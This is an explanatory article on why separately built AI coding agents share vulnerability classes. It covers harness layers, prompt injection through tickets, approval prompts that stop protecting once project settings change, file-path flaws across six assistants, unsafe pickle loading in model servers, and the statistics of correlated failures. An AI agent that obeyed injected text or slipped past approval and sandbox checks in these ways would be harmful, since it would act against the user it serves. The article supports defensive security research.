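# Why independently built AI agent tools share the same vulnerability classes

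## What an agent tool consists of and what a shared flaw is

In 2026 security researchers tested six competing AI coding assistants for the same weakness and found a form of it in all six, according to *GhostApproval*, by the cloud-security company Wiz. The assistants came from Amazon, Anthropic, Augment, Cursor, Google and Windsurf.

An agent tool is a product in which a language model reads files or web pages and acts through software. A coding assistant, for example, can search a project, change the code and run the tests. Through 2025 and 2026, researchers repeatedly found the same kind of flaw in many agent tools at once. Anyone who finds such a flaw in one product has to ask which other products share it, and the answer depends largely on which part of the product contains the flaw. The vendor writes some parts, while others come from suppliers that its competitors also use.

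### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a developer opens a project in a code editor and types: "The login test fails. Find the ticket about it and fix the bug."

The sentence goes first into the host editor, the code editor on which the tool is built or in which it runs. The best known is Microsoft's Visual Studio Code. Some vendors, such as Cursor, build their own editor from its open-source code, while others ship an extension. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) describes Cline, an agent that runs as an extension, reads and writes files, runs commands and asks for human approval before sensitive actions. Competing tools that use the same editor inherit the same settings and file handling, much of which is older than any agent. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI can run in a terminal without a host editor.

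The harness is the program around the model. It builds each request to the model, runs the tools the model calls, determines which actions can proceed without the user's consent, stores the conversation and recovers from failures (Joshi, 2026, *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*). For the login test, it combines the developer's sentence with the vendor's standing instructions, a list of available tools and, usually, any instruction files it finds in the project.

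Vendors mostly write this layer themselves. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses, roughly four million lines in total, and finds that none runs its agent on a general-purpose framework such as LangChain. So a common agent framework does not explain the flaws they share. The smallest has a core of about 100 lines and the largest, Codex, about 1.1 million. The harnesses do have some design choices in common; for example, eight of the eleven automatically load instruction files from the project. Some tools also share code. Alibaba's Qwen Code, which is not one of the eleven, is a fork of Google's Gemini CLI, meaning a copy that a different team now develops.

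The harness sends the assembled text to the model. A few companies train the leading models, and seven of the eleven harnesses work with models from several providers, so two rival products may well send the login request to the same model.

The model receives everything as one run of text, which makes prompt injection possible. In prompt injection, a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. If a stranger has written a sentence in the ticket that addresses AI assistants, the model may act on it as though the developer had typed it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that the technology does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. SQL injection is an older attack in which a database runs a visitor's input as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent it by sending the command and the data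 separately, but a model has no separate channel for data. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's view that the problem may never be completely fixed. Developers can train models to rank instructions above data, mark which text is data, or try to detect attacks, but the NCSC sees all of these as attempts to add a distinction to a technology that lacks it. The agency prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with legitimate powers that an outsider can steer into misusing them.

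The model can't open a file itself and can only output a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies details such as which file to read. Joshi's rule is that the model's reply is "a request, not a decision". The harness checks the request, runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, repeating this until the bug is fixed or the attempt fails. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists what a harness has to settle, including each tool's permissions, where it runs and how its results are handled. Vendors write this code separately, for nearly identical jobs. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compared thirteen open-source coding agents and found that they had between 0 and 37 tools each, but wherever the model chose its own actions, the tools covered reading, searching, editing and executing.

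Before it runs the tests, the harness may show a permission prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse an action. ("Prompt" can also mean the text sent to the model.) A permission prompt protects the user only if it describes the action accurately. Products differ widely in how they handle approval. Gemini CLI has four modes, from read-only to approving everything. OpenCode, an open-source harness, allows most actions inside the project by default. Codex can have a second model session review a command that would otherwise need the user's approval.

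The ticket is in an outside tracking system. The harness probably reaches it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to external tools and data that Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). A program called an MCP server connects the harness to the tracker. The server supplies descriptions of its tools for the model to read, and the harness passes it the model's calls. It may run remotely, or the harness may start it on the developer's own machine. Anyone can write a server, but one project maintains the specification and the main software kits. Barbaste and colleagues found support for MCP in eight of their eleven harnesses. The project's release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), put downloads of those kits at close to half a billion a month in July 2026, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*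 (2026) reported a fourfold rise within the year. These figures show how far the code has spread, but they are a poor measure of how many people use it because automated builds download the same kit repeatedly.

Last, the tests run as an ordinary process on the operating system, which comes from Microsoft, Apple or the Linux developers. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) stresses that a coding harness runs under the user's identity and so has the user's access to files, credentials and the network. This goes against the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 and under which a program gets only the access its job requires. A sandbox partly restores that principle by making the operating system block anything outside set limits, no matter what the model outputs or the user clicks.

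Harnesses that have a sandbox often build it from the same few parts. Codex, Gemini CLI and Claude Code can all use Bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. But Barbaste and colleagues found no built-in operating-system sandbox in Mistral Vibe, Pi, OpenCode, Aider or OpenClaw. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) also lists a different security mechanism for each of five harnesses it maps. A harmful request that fails in one product can therefore do damage in another.

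Outside material enters this chain at many points. Joshi lists six kinds of input that a harness should treat only as data until its permission layer allows otherwise: the model's own output, tool and web content, project files, extensions, text from other agents, and anything that starts work when nobody is watching. The list came from building one harness and testing ten others by hand, so it may be biased toward that first harness's design, but it is still a useful guide to where to look.

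### A bug, a class and a behaviour

Reports of a flaw "in many AI tools" often merge three different findings, and each calls for a different repair.

The simplest kind of shared flaw is the same bug in the same code. Anthropic publishes a reusable component, sandbox-runtime, which Claude Code offers as an option. An optional extension for Pi, a deliberately small rival harness, also uses it. An error in sandbox-runtime would therefore be one bug in two products, and one fix would work for both once each adopted the new version. Codex, however, compiles its own copy of Bubblewrap, so a fix to Bubblewrap protects Codex users only after OpenAI updates that copy.

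Different code can also contain the same vulnerability class, which is a kind of flaw defined by its mechanism. Each product may have its own instance. In the Wiz finding, the tools did not reliably establish where a file's name led before they used the file or asked for approval. The fix is to work out the true destination first and show it to the user, but each vendor has to do this in its own code.

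Two public numbering systems distinguish these ideas. A CWE number (Common Weakness Enumeration) identifies a type of weakness, and a CVE number (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifies one vulnerability in particular software. Wiz filed the common mechanism under CWE-61, a type that dates back decades. Amazon's instance became CVE-2026-12958 and Cursor's became CVE-2026-50549. When Wiz published, only these two of the six products had CVE numbers, so counting CVE numbers would have understated how widely the weakness was shared. Google's number was pending, and Anthropic disputed that its product had a vulnerability.

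Different products can also show the same model behaviour. OpenHands and OpenCode are separate harnesses, but a user can connect both to the same model. If that model obeys a sentence in a ticket that it should have treated as data, it may do so in both, even though the harnesses share no faulty code. The model may still respond differently in OpenHands, which puts markers around text from the project to label it as untrusted. The company that trains the model can try to change the behaviour, while a harness vendor can only limit its effects.

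A single incident can involve more than one of these. In the Wiz tests, the model had to follow text from an untrusted project, which is a behaviour, and the harness then had to mishandle a file, which is an instance of a class. Calling the whole incident "prompt injection" would direct attention to the model's maker and leave the file handling unfixed. The research literature has a similar imbalance. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2025) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and placed 66 percent at the "perception" layer, which includes prompt injection, and 4.7 percent at the "action" layer, which covers tool misuse and sandbox escape.

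### Why separate vendors can have the same flaws

A common cause is a single source, such as copied code or a shared protocol, that produces the same flaw in several products. Host editors are one example. According to BeyondMachines' *Researchers report a vulnerability class in AI powered development tools dubbed IDEsaster*, the security researcher Ari Marzouk reported more than 30 vulnerabilities in over ten products, and the attacks worked through features of the underlying editor.

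Failures are correlated when products fail together more often than they would if their flaws were independent. A common cause will produce this correlation, but it can also arise without one. Suppose half of all possible flaws are easy to avoid and half are hard to avoid, and each vendor has 10 percent of the easy ones and 90 percent of the hard ones. Each vendor then has 50 percent of all possible flaws. If those flaws were distributed at random, two vendors would share 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent, of the possible flaws. Instead, they would share 1 percent of the easy ones and 81 percent of the hard ones, which averages to 41 percent. The overlap is larger because both vendors have most of the flaws that are hard to avoid, even though neither copied from the other.

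Rombaut's comparison suggests where agent tools might have such places. Designs converged where outside constraints dominated, as with the kinds of tools, file-editing formats and command isolation. They diverged on open questions such as how to condense a long conversation. A flaw in file editing should then recur across products more often than a flaw in conversation summaries, though Rombaut compared architectures and did not count vulnerabilities.

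Vendors also watch each other. Barbaste and colleagues compared eight of their harnesses in April and July 2026 and concluded that "convergence became imitation". Codex had adopted, almost word for word, Claude Code's names for the points where a user's own scripts can intervene, and the developers of Hermes, another harness, credit four rivals in source code comments. Borrowing a name or an idea does not copy a bug, but it can carry over the assumption that led to one. Vendors also read the same published advice. The designs of the four harnesses from major model companies closely match Anthropic's public engineering guidance, though Barbaste and colleagues leave open whether the guidance shaped those designs or the companies arrived at them by facing the same problems.

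So the number of vendors is a poor guide to the number of independent chances to get something right. Someone who finds a flaw in one agent tool has several questions to answer, roughly in this order. Which other tools have it? Do more tools share it than chance would produce, given how common the mistake is? Did it come from copied code, a shared protocol or editor, a design choice that several teams made separately, or the model? How many products and users does it affect? Who must be told, and can one maintainer fix it for everyone or does each vendor need a private warning? Where should the fix go so that the next product built from the same parts does not bring the flaw back?

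## Testing other products and judging whether the overlap exceeds chance

After finding a flaw in one product, a researcher has to test others for it. Mindgard, an AI security testing company, has already done this on a large scale. Its *Vibe Check* (2026) describes an audit of the major AI coding tools, including OpenAI Codex, Amazon Kiro, Google Antigravity and Cursor. Mindgard researcher Piotr Ryciak presented the audit at a security conference and sorted the findings by how much an attack requires of the attacker and by what triggers it. Enyioha's *37 Vulnerabilities Exposed Across 15 AI IDEs* reports that Mindgard found 37 vulnerabilities in more than 15 tools and condensed them into 25 patterns. (An IDE is a code editor with other development tools built in.) Enyioha writes on behalf of OpenCode, one of the affected tools.

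### Turning a finding into a test

One of those patterns shows what a test across products needs. When a developer first opens a project, a coding tool usually asks whether to trust the folder. If the developer agrees, the tool can load the project's settings, some of which can start programs. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI all attached this approval to the folder, so settings that changed later took effect without the tool asking again. The fix is to store a fingerprint of the approved settings, check it against the current settings at the start of each session, and ask again if anything differs. Codex already computed such a fingerprint but did not use it to cancel an old approval.

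A bug found in Claude Code is easier to test for in other products if it is restated as a property that each product either has or lacks. For example, after a change to any project setting that can start a program, the tool asks for approval before it uses the new setting. The original bug report would name Claude Code's own files, so nobody could apply it to Codex unchanged. "Handles trust securely" would not work as a property, because two testers could look at the same product and disagree.

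Testing for a property also avoids the argument over what counts as a vulnerability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all closed Mindgard's reports without a fix, essentially because, in their view, a user who trusts a folder also trusts what later goes into it. OpenAI added that frequent prompts would tire users into approving everything. Yet when the security firm Check Point reported a closely related flaw in Cursor in 2025, Cursor fixed it within 13 days, and the flaw has a CVE number. A count of "vulnerable products" therefore depends partly on each vendor's policy. Counting products that don't ask for approval again avoids this problem because it relies only on what the products do, which none of the three vendors disputed.

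The test results need two labels besides "pass" and "fail": "not applicable" and "documented". A product that never loads settings from a project can't fail this test, so it belongs under "not applicable", because its builders never faced the problem. Mindgard cites Cursor's fix and Microsoft's documentation for Visual Studio Code, which describes the same control for MCP servers, as evidence that the repair is practical. Both are good reasons to expect a pass, but testers should list these products as "documented" until someone runs the test.

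Before testing any products, the investigator should write down the full list and the rule used to choose them, such as taking the ten with the most users. Otherwise the investigator can easily keep adding products that look likely to fail and run out of time for those that look sound.

That list should include products that lack the suspected cause. Suppose an investigator suspects a shared component, tests six products that use it and six that don't, and finds that all six with the component fail and the other six pass. If the component had nothing to do with the flaw, the chance of the six failures landing on those six products would be 1 in 924. If all twelve fail, the component explains very little, and the investigator would have missed this by testing only the products that use it. Mindgard's example contains a small comparison of this kind. The three tools that failed all run in a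 terminal, while the two that Mindgard credits with the control are an editor and a product built from that editor's code. The three failures therefore probably did not come from a defect inherited from a host editor.

Agent tools change quickly, so a test result may hold only for the version tested. Someone who tested Cursor's approval of MCP servers just before the 2025 fix would have correctly recorded the opposite result from someone who tested it just after. By contrast, Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* follows a different flaw, in Cursor for Windows, which Mindgard reported in December 2025 and still found more than six months and 197 versions later, a rate of about one new version a day.

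A version number alone doesn't identify what the investigator tested. Research by the security firm NCC Group, reported by IT Brief New Zealand, found that protections vary widely with the product, operating system and configuration. Graphical and command-line versions of one product may use different controls, and some tools have their sandbox off by default. A result such as "Codex passes" is therefore incomplete without the date, version, operating system, interface and settings, as well as the model if the property depends on model behavior. Default settings are the natural place to start, since a tester can make many products pass by switching on options that few users know about.

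### How selection misleads

The totals of 37 flaws, 15 tools and 25 patterns don't support a claim of heavy overlap. If each flaw belongs to one pattern and each pattern has at least one flaw, only 12 flaws can be repeats. At most 12 patterns can then have turned up more than once, so at least 13 turned up exactly once. There are 375 possible pairs of a pattern and a tool, and 37 flaws would account for about 10 percent of them.

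Even that 10 percent isn't a failure rate, because an empty cell can mean that a tool passed or that nobody ran the test. The count also depends on what qualifies as one flaw. Mindgard found nine further routes to the same missing check in Claude Code, which could count as one flaw or ten. A useful measure of overlap between products counts at most one failure per product for each property, however many routes lead to it.

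More generally, published sweeps are mostly the ones that found something, because hardly anyone writes up a finding that a flaw in one product, such as Cursor, is absent from its rivals. Wiz reported its weakness in all six products it tested, and Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'* describes an attack chain that affects every major AI-integrated editor tested.

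How much selective publication distorts the picture depends on how common the vulnerability class is. Suppose each product has a given class with a probability of one half, independently of the others. All six products will then have it one time in 64, so researchers who test for 100 such classes can expect to find one or two in every product by chance, and those are the ones people will read about. If the probability is 10 percent, all six will have the class by chance once in a million tries, and no plausible number of unpublished tests could account for the result. Investigators rarely know which case applies. The easiest way to help readers judge is to publish the number of classes tested, including those that led nowhere.

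The product in which a researcher first finds a flaw is not evidence of overlap, because it is in the sample only because it has the flaw. If the researcher then finds the same flaw in five other products, only those five results are informative.

Definitions can also shift to fit the results. For example, one tool might not request approval again after a setting changes, another might request it too late, and a third might never request it. Only the first clearly fits the definition "does not renew approval after a change", while all three fit "mishandles trust in the project". Both descriptions are accurate, but an investigator who chooses the broader one after seeing the results makes it almost certain that every tool will fail, and also groups together three mistakes that need different repairs. Investigators can avoid this by settling the definition on the first two or three products,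 then leaving it unchanged and counting only the products tested afterwards.

### Why separate teams fail on the same problems

If the flaw still turns up in all the other products after these steps, the investigator needs an independence baseline to judge whether the overlap exceeds chance. This baseline is the amount of overlap expected if each product acquired its flaws separately.

Engineers were arguing about that number long before AI agents existed, because of a technique called N-version programming. In 1978 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed that several teams write the same program separately, so that a computer could run all the versions at once and take the majority answer. Airbus used a two-program variant for the wing flaps of the A310. The technique should be very reliable if the versions rarely fail on the same input, and people assumed this was so because the teams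 worked separately.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, trace the theoretical objection back to David Eckhardt and Larry Lee, who showed in 1985 why separately built programs can still fail on the same problems. Their model gives each problem a difficulty, θ, the probability that a randomly chosen builder gets it wrong. For agent tools, a problem could be how to store a user's approval, and a builder who gets it wrong ships the flaw.

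Take one problem with difficulty θ. Two builders who work separately both fail on it with probability θ × θ. Averaging over all problems gives

P(both fail) = E(θ²) = (E θ)² + Var θ

where E θ is the average difficulty and Var θ, the variance, measures how much difficulty differs from problem to problem. The term (E θ)² is the independence baseline. Variance is never negative, so two builders fail together at least as often as the baseline predicts, and they match it only if all problems are equally hard. The 41 percent overlap in the earlier example of easy and hard flaws comes from this formula: 0.25 from the baseline plus 0.16 from the variance.

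Suppose that 10 percent of problems have θ = 0.8 and the other 90 percent have θ = 0.02. The average difficulty is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.098, so a typical product fails on about one problem in ten. If failures were independent, the probability that six products all fail on a given problem would be 0.098⁶. Under the model, it is 0.1 × 0.8⁶ plus a negligible amount from the easy problems.

| Event | Independence baseline | Two levels of difficulty |
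|---|---|---|
| Two chosen products both fail | 0.96% | 6.4% |
| A second product fails, given that the first did | 9.8% | 66% |
| Six chosen products all fail | about 9 in 10 million | about 2.6 in 100 |
| Five other products all fail, given that the first did | about 9 in a million | about 27 in 100 |

The last row describes the investigator's actual position, having found the flaw in one product with five left to test. Finding that first flaw has already raised the chance that the problem is a hard one from 10 percent to 82 percent. All five remaining products will then have the flaw about one time in four, even though no builder copied anything from another. Finding it in all six products is therefore weak evidence for copied code or any other specific source.

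The model does not explain why a problem is hard. The value of θ is high whether the problem is intrinsically awkward or every builder has read the same misleading example. Ron and colleagues summarise the argument that programmers who share training, a language or reference materials tend to misread a specification in the same way. The variance therefore combines two causes that an investigator would want to separate, since a misleading example can be corrected by its author.

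Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to builders who use different development methods. Each method has its own difficulties, θ_A and θ_B, and the formula becomes

P(both fail) = E θ_A × E θ_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same problems are hard for both methods, but unlike a variance, it can also be negative. In the example, suppose that method B has as many hard problems as method A but none in common with it. Two products, one built by each method, will then both fail on 0.35 percent of problems, less than the 0.96 percent that independence predicts. If half of the hard problems are common to both methods, the figure is 3.4 percent. In this model, having separate vendors matters less than having vendors whose products fail on different problems. A team that starts from operating-system limits and adds conveniences might produce different failures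 from a team that starts from a helpful assistant and adds restrictions, though nobody seems to have measured this.

### Two experiments, forty years apart

Knight and Leveson published the classic test in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine, each write a Pascal program from the same specification. The program reads simulated radar points, checks 15 conditions, many of them geometric, and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile.

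Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a shared set would not filter out the same faults from every program. All 27 programs then ran on the same million random cases. A program failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed at once on two of those. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that about 127 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. In the original analysis, the observed count was about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, far more than the 2.33 needed to reject independence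 at the chosen confidence level.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Every shared fault in the preliminary analysis occurred at both universities, so local teaching doesn't explain the overlap. Inexperience doesn't seem to explain it either, because the program by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and when asked, the students named surprisingly similar parts as the hardest. Testing may also remove the mistakes unique to one program and leave the common ones. If so, a vendor's ordinary testing would improve its product while making the remaining flaws more like its rivals'.

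Four of the programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. This mistake made the programs fail between 71 and 206 times each, but more than one of them failed on the same case only eight times. Because the same fault can show up on different inputs in different programs, an investigator who takes the exact demonstration that worked on one agent tool and replays it on another can get a false pass. A sweep therefore needs several tests of the property for each product, adapted to how that product works, and ideally someone should also read the code where it is open.

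The experiment used only one problem and fairly short programs, of 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson stressed that the result might not extend to other applications. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the work, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of describing it inaccurately.

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with coding agents instead of students. They used five agent tools (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with a total of 23 models, and had each combination write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Each of the 69 resulting configurations produced one program from the original specification, 15 worked examples and a supplied function for comparing numbers. The prompt did not suggest an algorithm.

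Forty-eight programs passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 21 attempts failed. In 12 of those failures the configuration did not produce the required program, in five the program crashed, and in four it gave wrong answers. All six of Cursor's programs passed, but only eight of Gemini's 15 did. The 48 passing programs then ran on a million random cases, and 27 of them never failed.

The other 21 did not fail independently. Two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, against 115 expected, a difference of 29 standard deviations. The excess was larger within each language, from about 17 times the expected number in Python to 155 times in Pascal. The Shape of Code recalculated the figures by language and got somewhat different counts, such as 57 expected coincidences in Python compared with 24 from Ron and colleagues, but the excess is so large that the difference hardly matters.

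Most of the overlap comes from one geometry mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, so the program needs to find the smallest circle that contains them. Many of the programs instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three points. The two circles are the same for a compact triangle, but for a long, flat one the circumcircle can be much larger than the smallest containing circle, which is only as wide as the triangle's longest side. These programs therefore reject some sets of points that would fit.

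Ron and colleagues calculated the correlation between failures for every pair of programs that had both failed at least once, with a value of 1 meaning that the two failed on exactly the same cases. Of 210 such pairs, 121 scored exactly 1. With 21 programs, that number is possible only if sixteen failed on identical cases and two of the others matched each other. The figure of 419 coincident failures recurs in each of the three languages, which suggests that a single set of about 419 cases accounts for nearly all of the 429.

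Using a different agent tool made only a modest difference. Among pairs of failing programs from the same tool, 34 of 52 (65 percent) failed on identical cases, compared with 87 of 158 (55 percent) among pairs from different tools. Pairs from different tools were also more likely to show no positive correlation (32 percent against 12 percent), so the variety had some value. Changing the language had a similar effect, with 81 of 146 pairs (55 percent) failing on identical cases. The mistake was avoidable, since none of the admitted Codex programs failed any case.

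Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. This explanation is persuasive for two conditions about angles, because the text allows two readings that are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. The circle mistake seems to have more to do with the difficulty of the problem than with unclear wording. Whether three points fit inside a circle has one answer, and the programs that got it wrong had taken a shortcut.

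Voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let each group decide by majority. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the share with no failures rose from 56 percent of programs to 68 percent of groups. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed 419 times. Voting removes a mistake only when one of the three programs makes it alone, and about a quarter of the groups contain at least two of the sixteen identical programs. Developers normally run one agent tool, not three that vote, so this gain does not carry over directly to the security of the tools.

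The study used one specification and took one sample from each configuration. A second run of the same tool and model might have made the circle mistake even if the first did not, so a comparison between two individual tools means little. The experiment also tested the code agents write rather than the harness code inside them, so its results are relevant to harness code to the extent that vendors use coding agents to build their products.

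Security also differs from both experiments in how the test cases arise. Ron and colleagues drew theirs at random, and the mistake shared by sixteen programs, a third of those in the study, appeared in about 0.04 percent of the cases. A program with the mistake would have had about a 92 percent chance of passing 200 random tests. An attacker would instead look for a case that triggers the mistake, and one such case would make all sixteen programs fail. An attacker can therefore reliably cause a shared failure that is rare in ordinary use.

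### The choice of baseline

Both experiments compared the observed overlap with a baseline in which each program has its own failure rate and every test case is equally hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that any claim of excess agreement depends on the choice of baseline and on the population the analyst studies. They study language models answering questions, but their argument applies equally to products and flaws.

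Jo and colleagues started from earlier studies of correlated errors, which had found that language models agree more often than their accuracy would predict. Their first dataset has 72 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions. The models look strongly correlated against a baseline that uses only accuracy. Jo and colleagues then added the difficulty of each question to the baseline, using a standard method from psychological testing called item response theory. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than the new baseline predicted. Much of the apparent agreement had come from models getting the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong.

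This is the same as Eckhardt and Lee's variance. In their formula, uneven difficulty makes failures coincide, whereas Jo and colleagues subtract its effect in their richer baseline and call the remainder monoculture. Ron and colleagues' rejection of independence therefore shows that the programs fail together, but not whether the cause is hard geometry or similar training. There is some evidence that hard geometry contributes. A later analysis of the students' programs from the 1980s traced most of their coincident failures to a few categories of fault, chiefly in particular geometric computations, and language-model training can't explain those failures because students wrote the programs.

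The second experiment by Jo and colleagues had the opposite result. They kept question difficulty in the baseline and analysed only OpenAI's models, which should resemble each other. The correlation shrank to noise because the method had no other models for comparison and classed every question that these models missed as hard. The correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies, which got some of those questions right. Monoculture is therefore hardest to detect when the models being compared are most alike.

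They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement. Adding detail to the baseline therefore doesn't always improve it, and the analyst has to decide on substantive grounds which similarities to treat as expected. They could not settle the question for the 72 models. They concluded that some monoculture was present in a larger set of 451 mostly open models, because those models formed two clusters that matched who had made them better than which subjects they were good at.

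The choice of programs has a similar effect in the coding-agent experiment. The worst program failed so often that it alone accounts for about 85 of the 115 coincidences expected under independence. Without it, the expected number falls to about 30 while the observed number stays at 419 or more, so the ratio of observed to expected coincidences rises from less than four to about fourteen. Both ratios are correct, but they give different impressions of how alike the programs are.

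Testing six agent tools for one flaw provides less evidence about why they share it than either study does. If all six fail, the flaw may be hard for everyone to avoid, or the tools may all have got it from the same source, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. Products that pass help to distinguish them, particularly if they lack the suspected cause. Results for other vulnerability classes in the same products also help, because two tools that share rare flaws as well as common ones are more likely to have a common source. Evidence from outside the sample can help to estimate how hard a flaw is to avoid. For example, the age of the weakness that Wiz found suggests that programmers find it hard to avoid with or without AI.

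An investigator should therefore publish the property as worded before the tests, the rule for choosing products, and a result for every product on the list with its version and settings. The investigator should also name the product where the flaw was first found, exclude it from the rate, and disclose how many other classes were tried. The overlap should be compared with at least two baselines, one that assumes a constant failure rate and one that allows for difficulty, with the reason for each. Jo and colleagues recommend comparing results across all reasonable baselines. If the conclusion holds across the baselines, it is fairly safe. If it doesn't, the investigator has to look for an explanation, such as a shared origin among the failing products.

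The opposite error is to treat a lack of overlap as proof of independence. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires. Sweeps of agent tools are limited more simply by the small number of products to test.

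Suppose a report covers eleven products chosen in advance, of which seven failed, three passed and one lacked the relevant feature. Excluding the product where the flaw was first found, six of the nine testable products failed: four of the five that use a certain component and two of the four that do not. If the component were irrelevant, a split at least that lopsided in that direction would still turn up about 40 percent of the time, so this is weak evidence that the component is to blame. Counts from samples this small can help investigators decide where to look for a common cause, but someone then has to trace the code, the protocol or the design decision to find out whether it is there.

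## Tracing flaws to copied code

Copying is usually the easiest common cause to prove, because teams working separately rarely write identical code. Where the code is open, an investigator can compare the faulty files from different products for signs that one came from another.

### Why a repair does not reach a copy

A project can include someone else's code as a dependency or as a copy. With a dependency, developers list the package's name and version, and an installation tool fetches it. Security scanners can read that list and alert developers to upgrade to a fixed version. Products normally include MCP's official SDKs as dependencies.

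When a developer copies code into a project's own files, the copy has no link to the original, and sometimes only that developer knows it exists. Fixing the original doesn't fix the copy. A scanner that looks for package names won't find the copy. The copy may also have no CVE number of its own, and a search for the original's number will miss it.

A fork keeps the original project's history, which makes later fixes easier to merge, but they don't carry over automatically. When Google fixes a flaw in Gemini CLI, Alibaba's developers have to merge the fix into their fork, Qwen Code. Merging gets harder as the two programs diverge.

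Copied code was spreading vulnerabilities long before AI agent tools existed. *A Slicing-Based Approach for Detecting and Patching Vulnerable Code Clones* (2025) cites CVE-2006-3084, a flaw whose code turned up in 42 systems. Researchers identified vulnerabilities in 28 of them, and 20 of those cases were new. The other 14 are a reminder that a product can contain the copied code without being vulnerable, for instance if its developers changed the dangerous lines. Investigators who find a copy therefore still need to test the product.

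### What counts as proof

The best evidence that code was copied is a written acknowledgement. Developers who adapt a file often say so in a comment at the top, partly because many open-source licences require them to keep the original's notices. A quick search of the project for phrases such as "adapted from" can find these comments.

Without such a line, the investigator has to judge a resemblance by how likely two separate teams would have been to produce it. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance beforehand that project B copied from project A, and both call the same library function. If a copy would keep that call 95 percent of the time, but half of all independent teams would have chosen the function anyway, the match raises the probability of copying only to about 32 percent. Now suppose both files contain the same misspelled comment. If a copy would keep it 60 percent of the time and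 an independent team would write it once in a thousand, the probability rises above 99 percent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why useless details are the best clues. Independent teams are unlikely to produce the same misspelling, unused variable or name left over from another project, but they may well make the same easy mistake.

Commit dates can help show which of two similar files was copied from the other. A version-control system such as Git records each change as a dated commit, and a file that first appeared in 2025 can't be the source of one from 2023. Dates don't prove copying, since both files may come from a third one, such as an example in a library's documentation. Forks leave firmer evidence because Git computes each commit's identifier from its contents and history, so two projects that contain the same identifier share history. *Did You Forkget It?* (2025)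 uses this shared history to look for forks that still contain flaws already fixed elsewhere. A fork is a strong candidate if it has the commit that introduced a flaw but lacks the one that fixed it, although its developers may have written their own fix.

For copies without a shared history, clone-detection tools search large amounts of code for fragments that resemble a known flaw. Unlike ordinary duplicate finders, they must also distinguish the vulnerable version from the repaired one, which may differ by a single line. *VulCoCo* (2025) reports that existing tools can be precise but often miss copies that someone has edited or restructured. Its benchmark contains 1,000 labelled candidates, some from vulnerable functions and some from fixed ones. The slicing approach tries to handle such edits by following only the variables involved in the flaw and ignoring the surrounding code. A clean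 result is still weak evidence that nobody copied anything, particularly if the second team renamed and reorganised the code.

### ShadowMQ

The best-documented recent case is ShadowMQ, a flaw that the security company Oligo Security found in six model-serving programs and named in November 2025. These programs load a language model onto processors and answer requests for its output. A harness may call a model that one of them runs, but they are not agent tools themselves. SGLang, one of the six, lists Cursor as an adopter, but the listing doesn't show that Cursor used a vulnerable configuration.

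A large model often runs across several processes or machines that have to exchange data. Many Python projects do this with ZeroMQ, a messaging library, through the pyzmq package. The sender has to turn its Python objects into bytes, and the receiver has to rebuild them. Python's built-in pickle format can do this for almost any object without a predefined message format.

Pickle is so flexible because a pickled message contains instructions as well as data. According to CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities, these instructions describe how to reconstruct each object, and Python executes them when it loads the message. The instructions can name a function to call and the values to give it, so loading a pickle from a stranger lets the stranger run code. Python's documentation warns against doing this.

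When a program loads pickles from a network socket, the endpoint through which it receives messages, an attacker may be able to exploit it remotely. If the socket doesn't authenticate senders, anyone who can reach it can send code that runs with the program's permissions. The code runs while the message loads, so checking the message afterward is too late.

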